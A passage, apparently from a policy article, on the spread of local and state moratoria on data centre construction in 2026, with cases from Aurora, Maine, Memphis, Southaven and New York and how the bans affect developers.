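These objections have spread quickly. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026 by 4 November, and they favoured tighter controls in 46 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

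Most of the bans are narrow enough that a developer can build elsewhere. In Aurora, Colorado, Vantage Data Centers abandoned a 500 MW project after months of protest, and on 23 November the council paused new applications in much of the city. But the pause did not cover undeveloped land to the east, and Microsoft had applied to build another data centre hours before it began, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. New York's order has had little effect on the industry so far, because few of the largest data centres were planned there.

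National Law Review notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that sites with permits and power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. A ban can therefore help the companies that built first, which include the developers of the largest models.

Local opposition could still hinder both of the main ways around the grid's limits. Linking sites means getting permits from several local governments instead of one. On-site gas plants avoid the queue for a grid connection but pollute the air nearby. In Southaven, Mississippi, the NAACP and other groups have sued over turbines that power SpaceXAI's data centres. In October a federal judge refused the Trump administration's request to dismiss the case, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*. On the same day, the Memphis council rejected a one-year pause on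 new data centres and passed a 135-day pause instead.

New York plans to replace its ban on new hyperscale data centres with higher costs. The state will lift the ban once it has set environmental standards, and data centres will have to pay more for their energy or supply their own, according to *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, from Governor Hochul's office. Local governments will get a formula for negotiating payments towards infrastructure and child care. Some legislators want stricter rules, and a bill to impose them was on its way to the governor in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).
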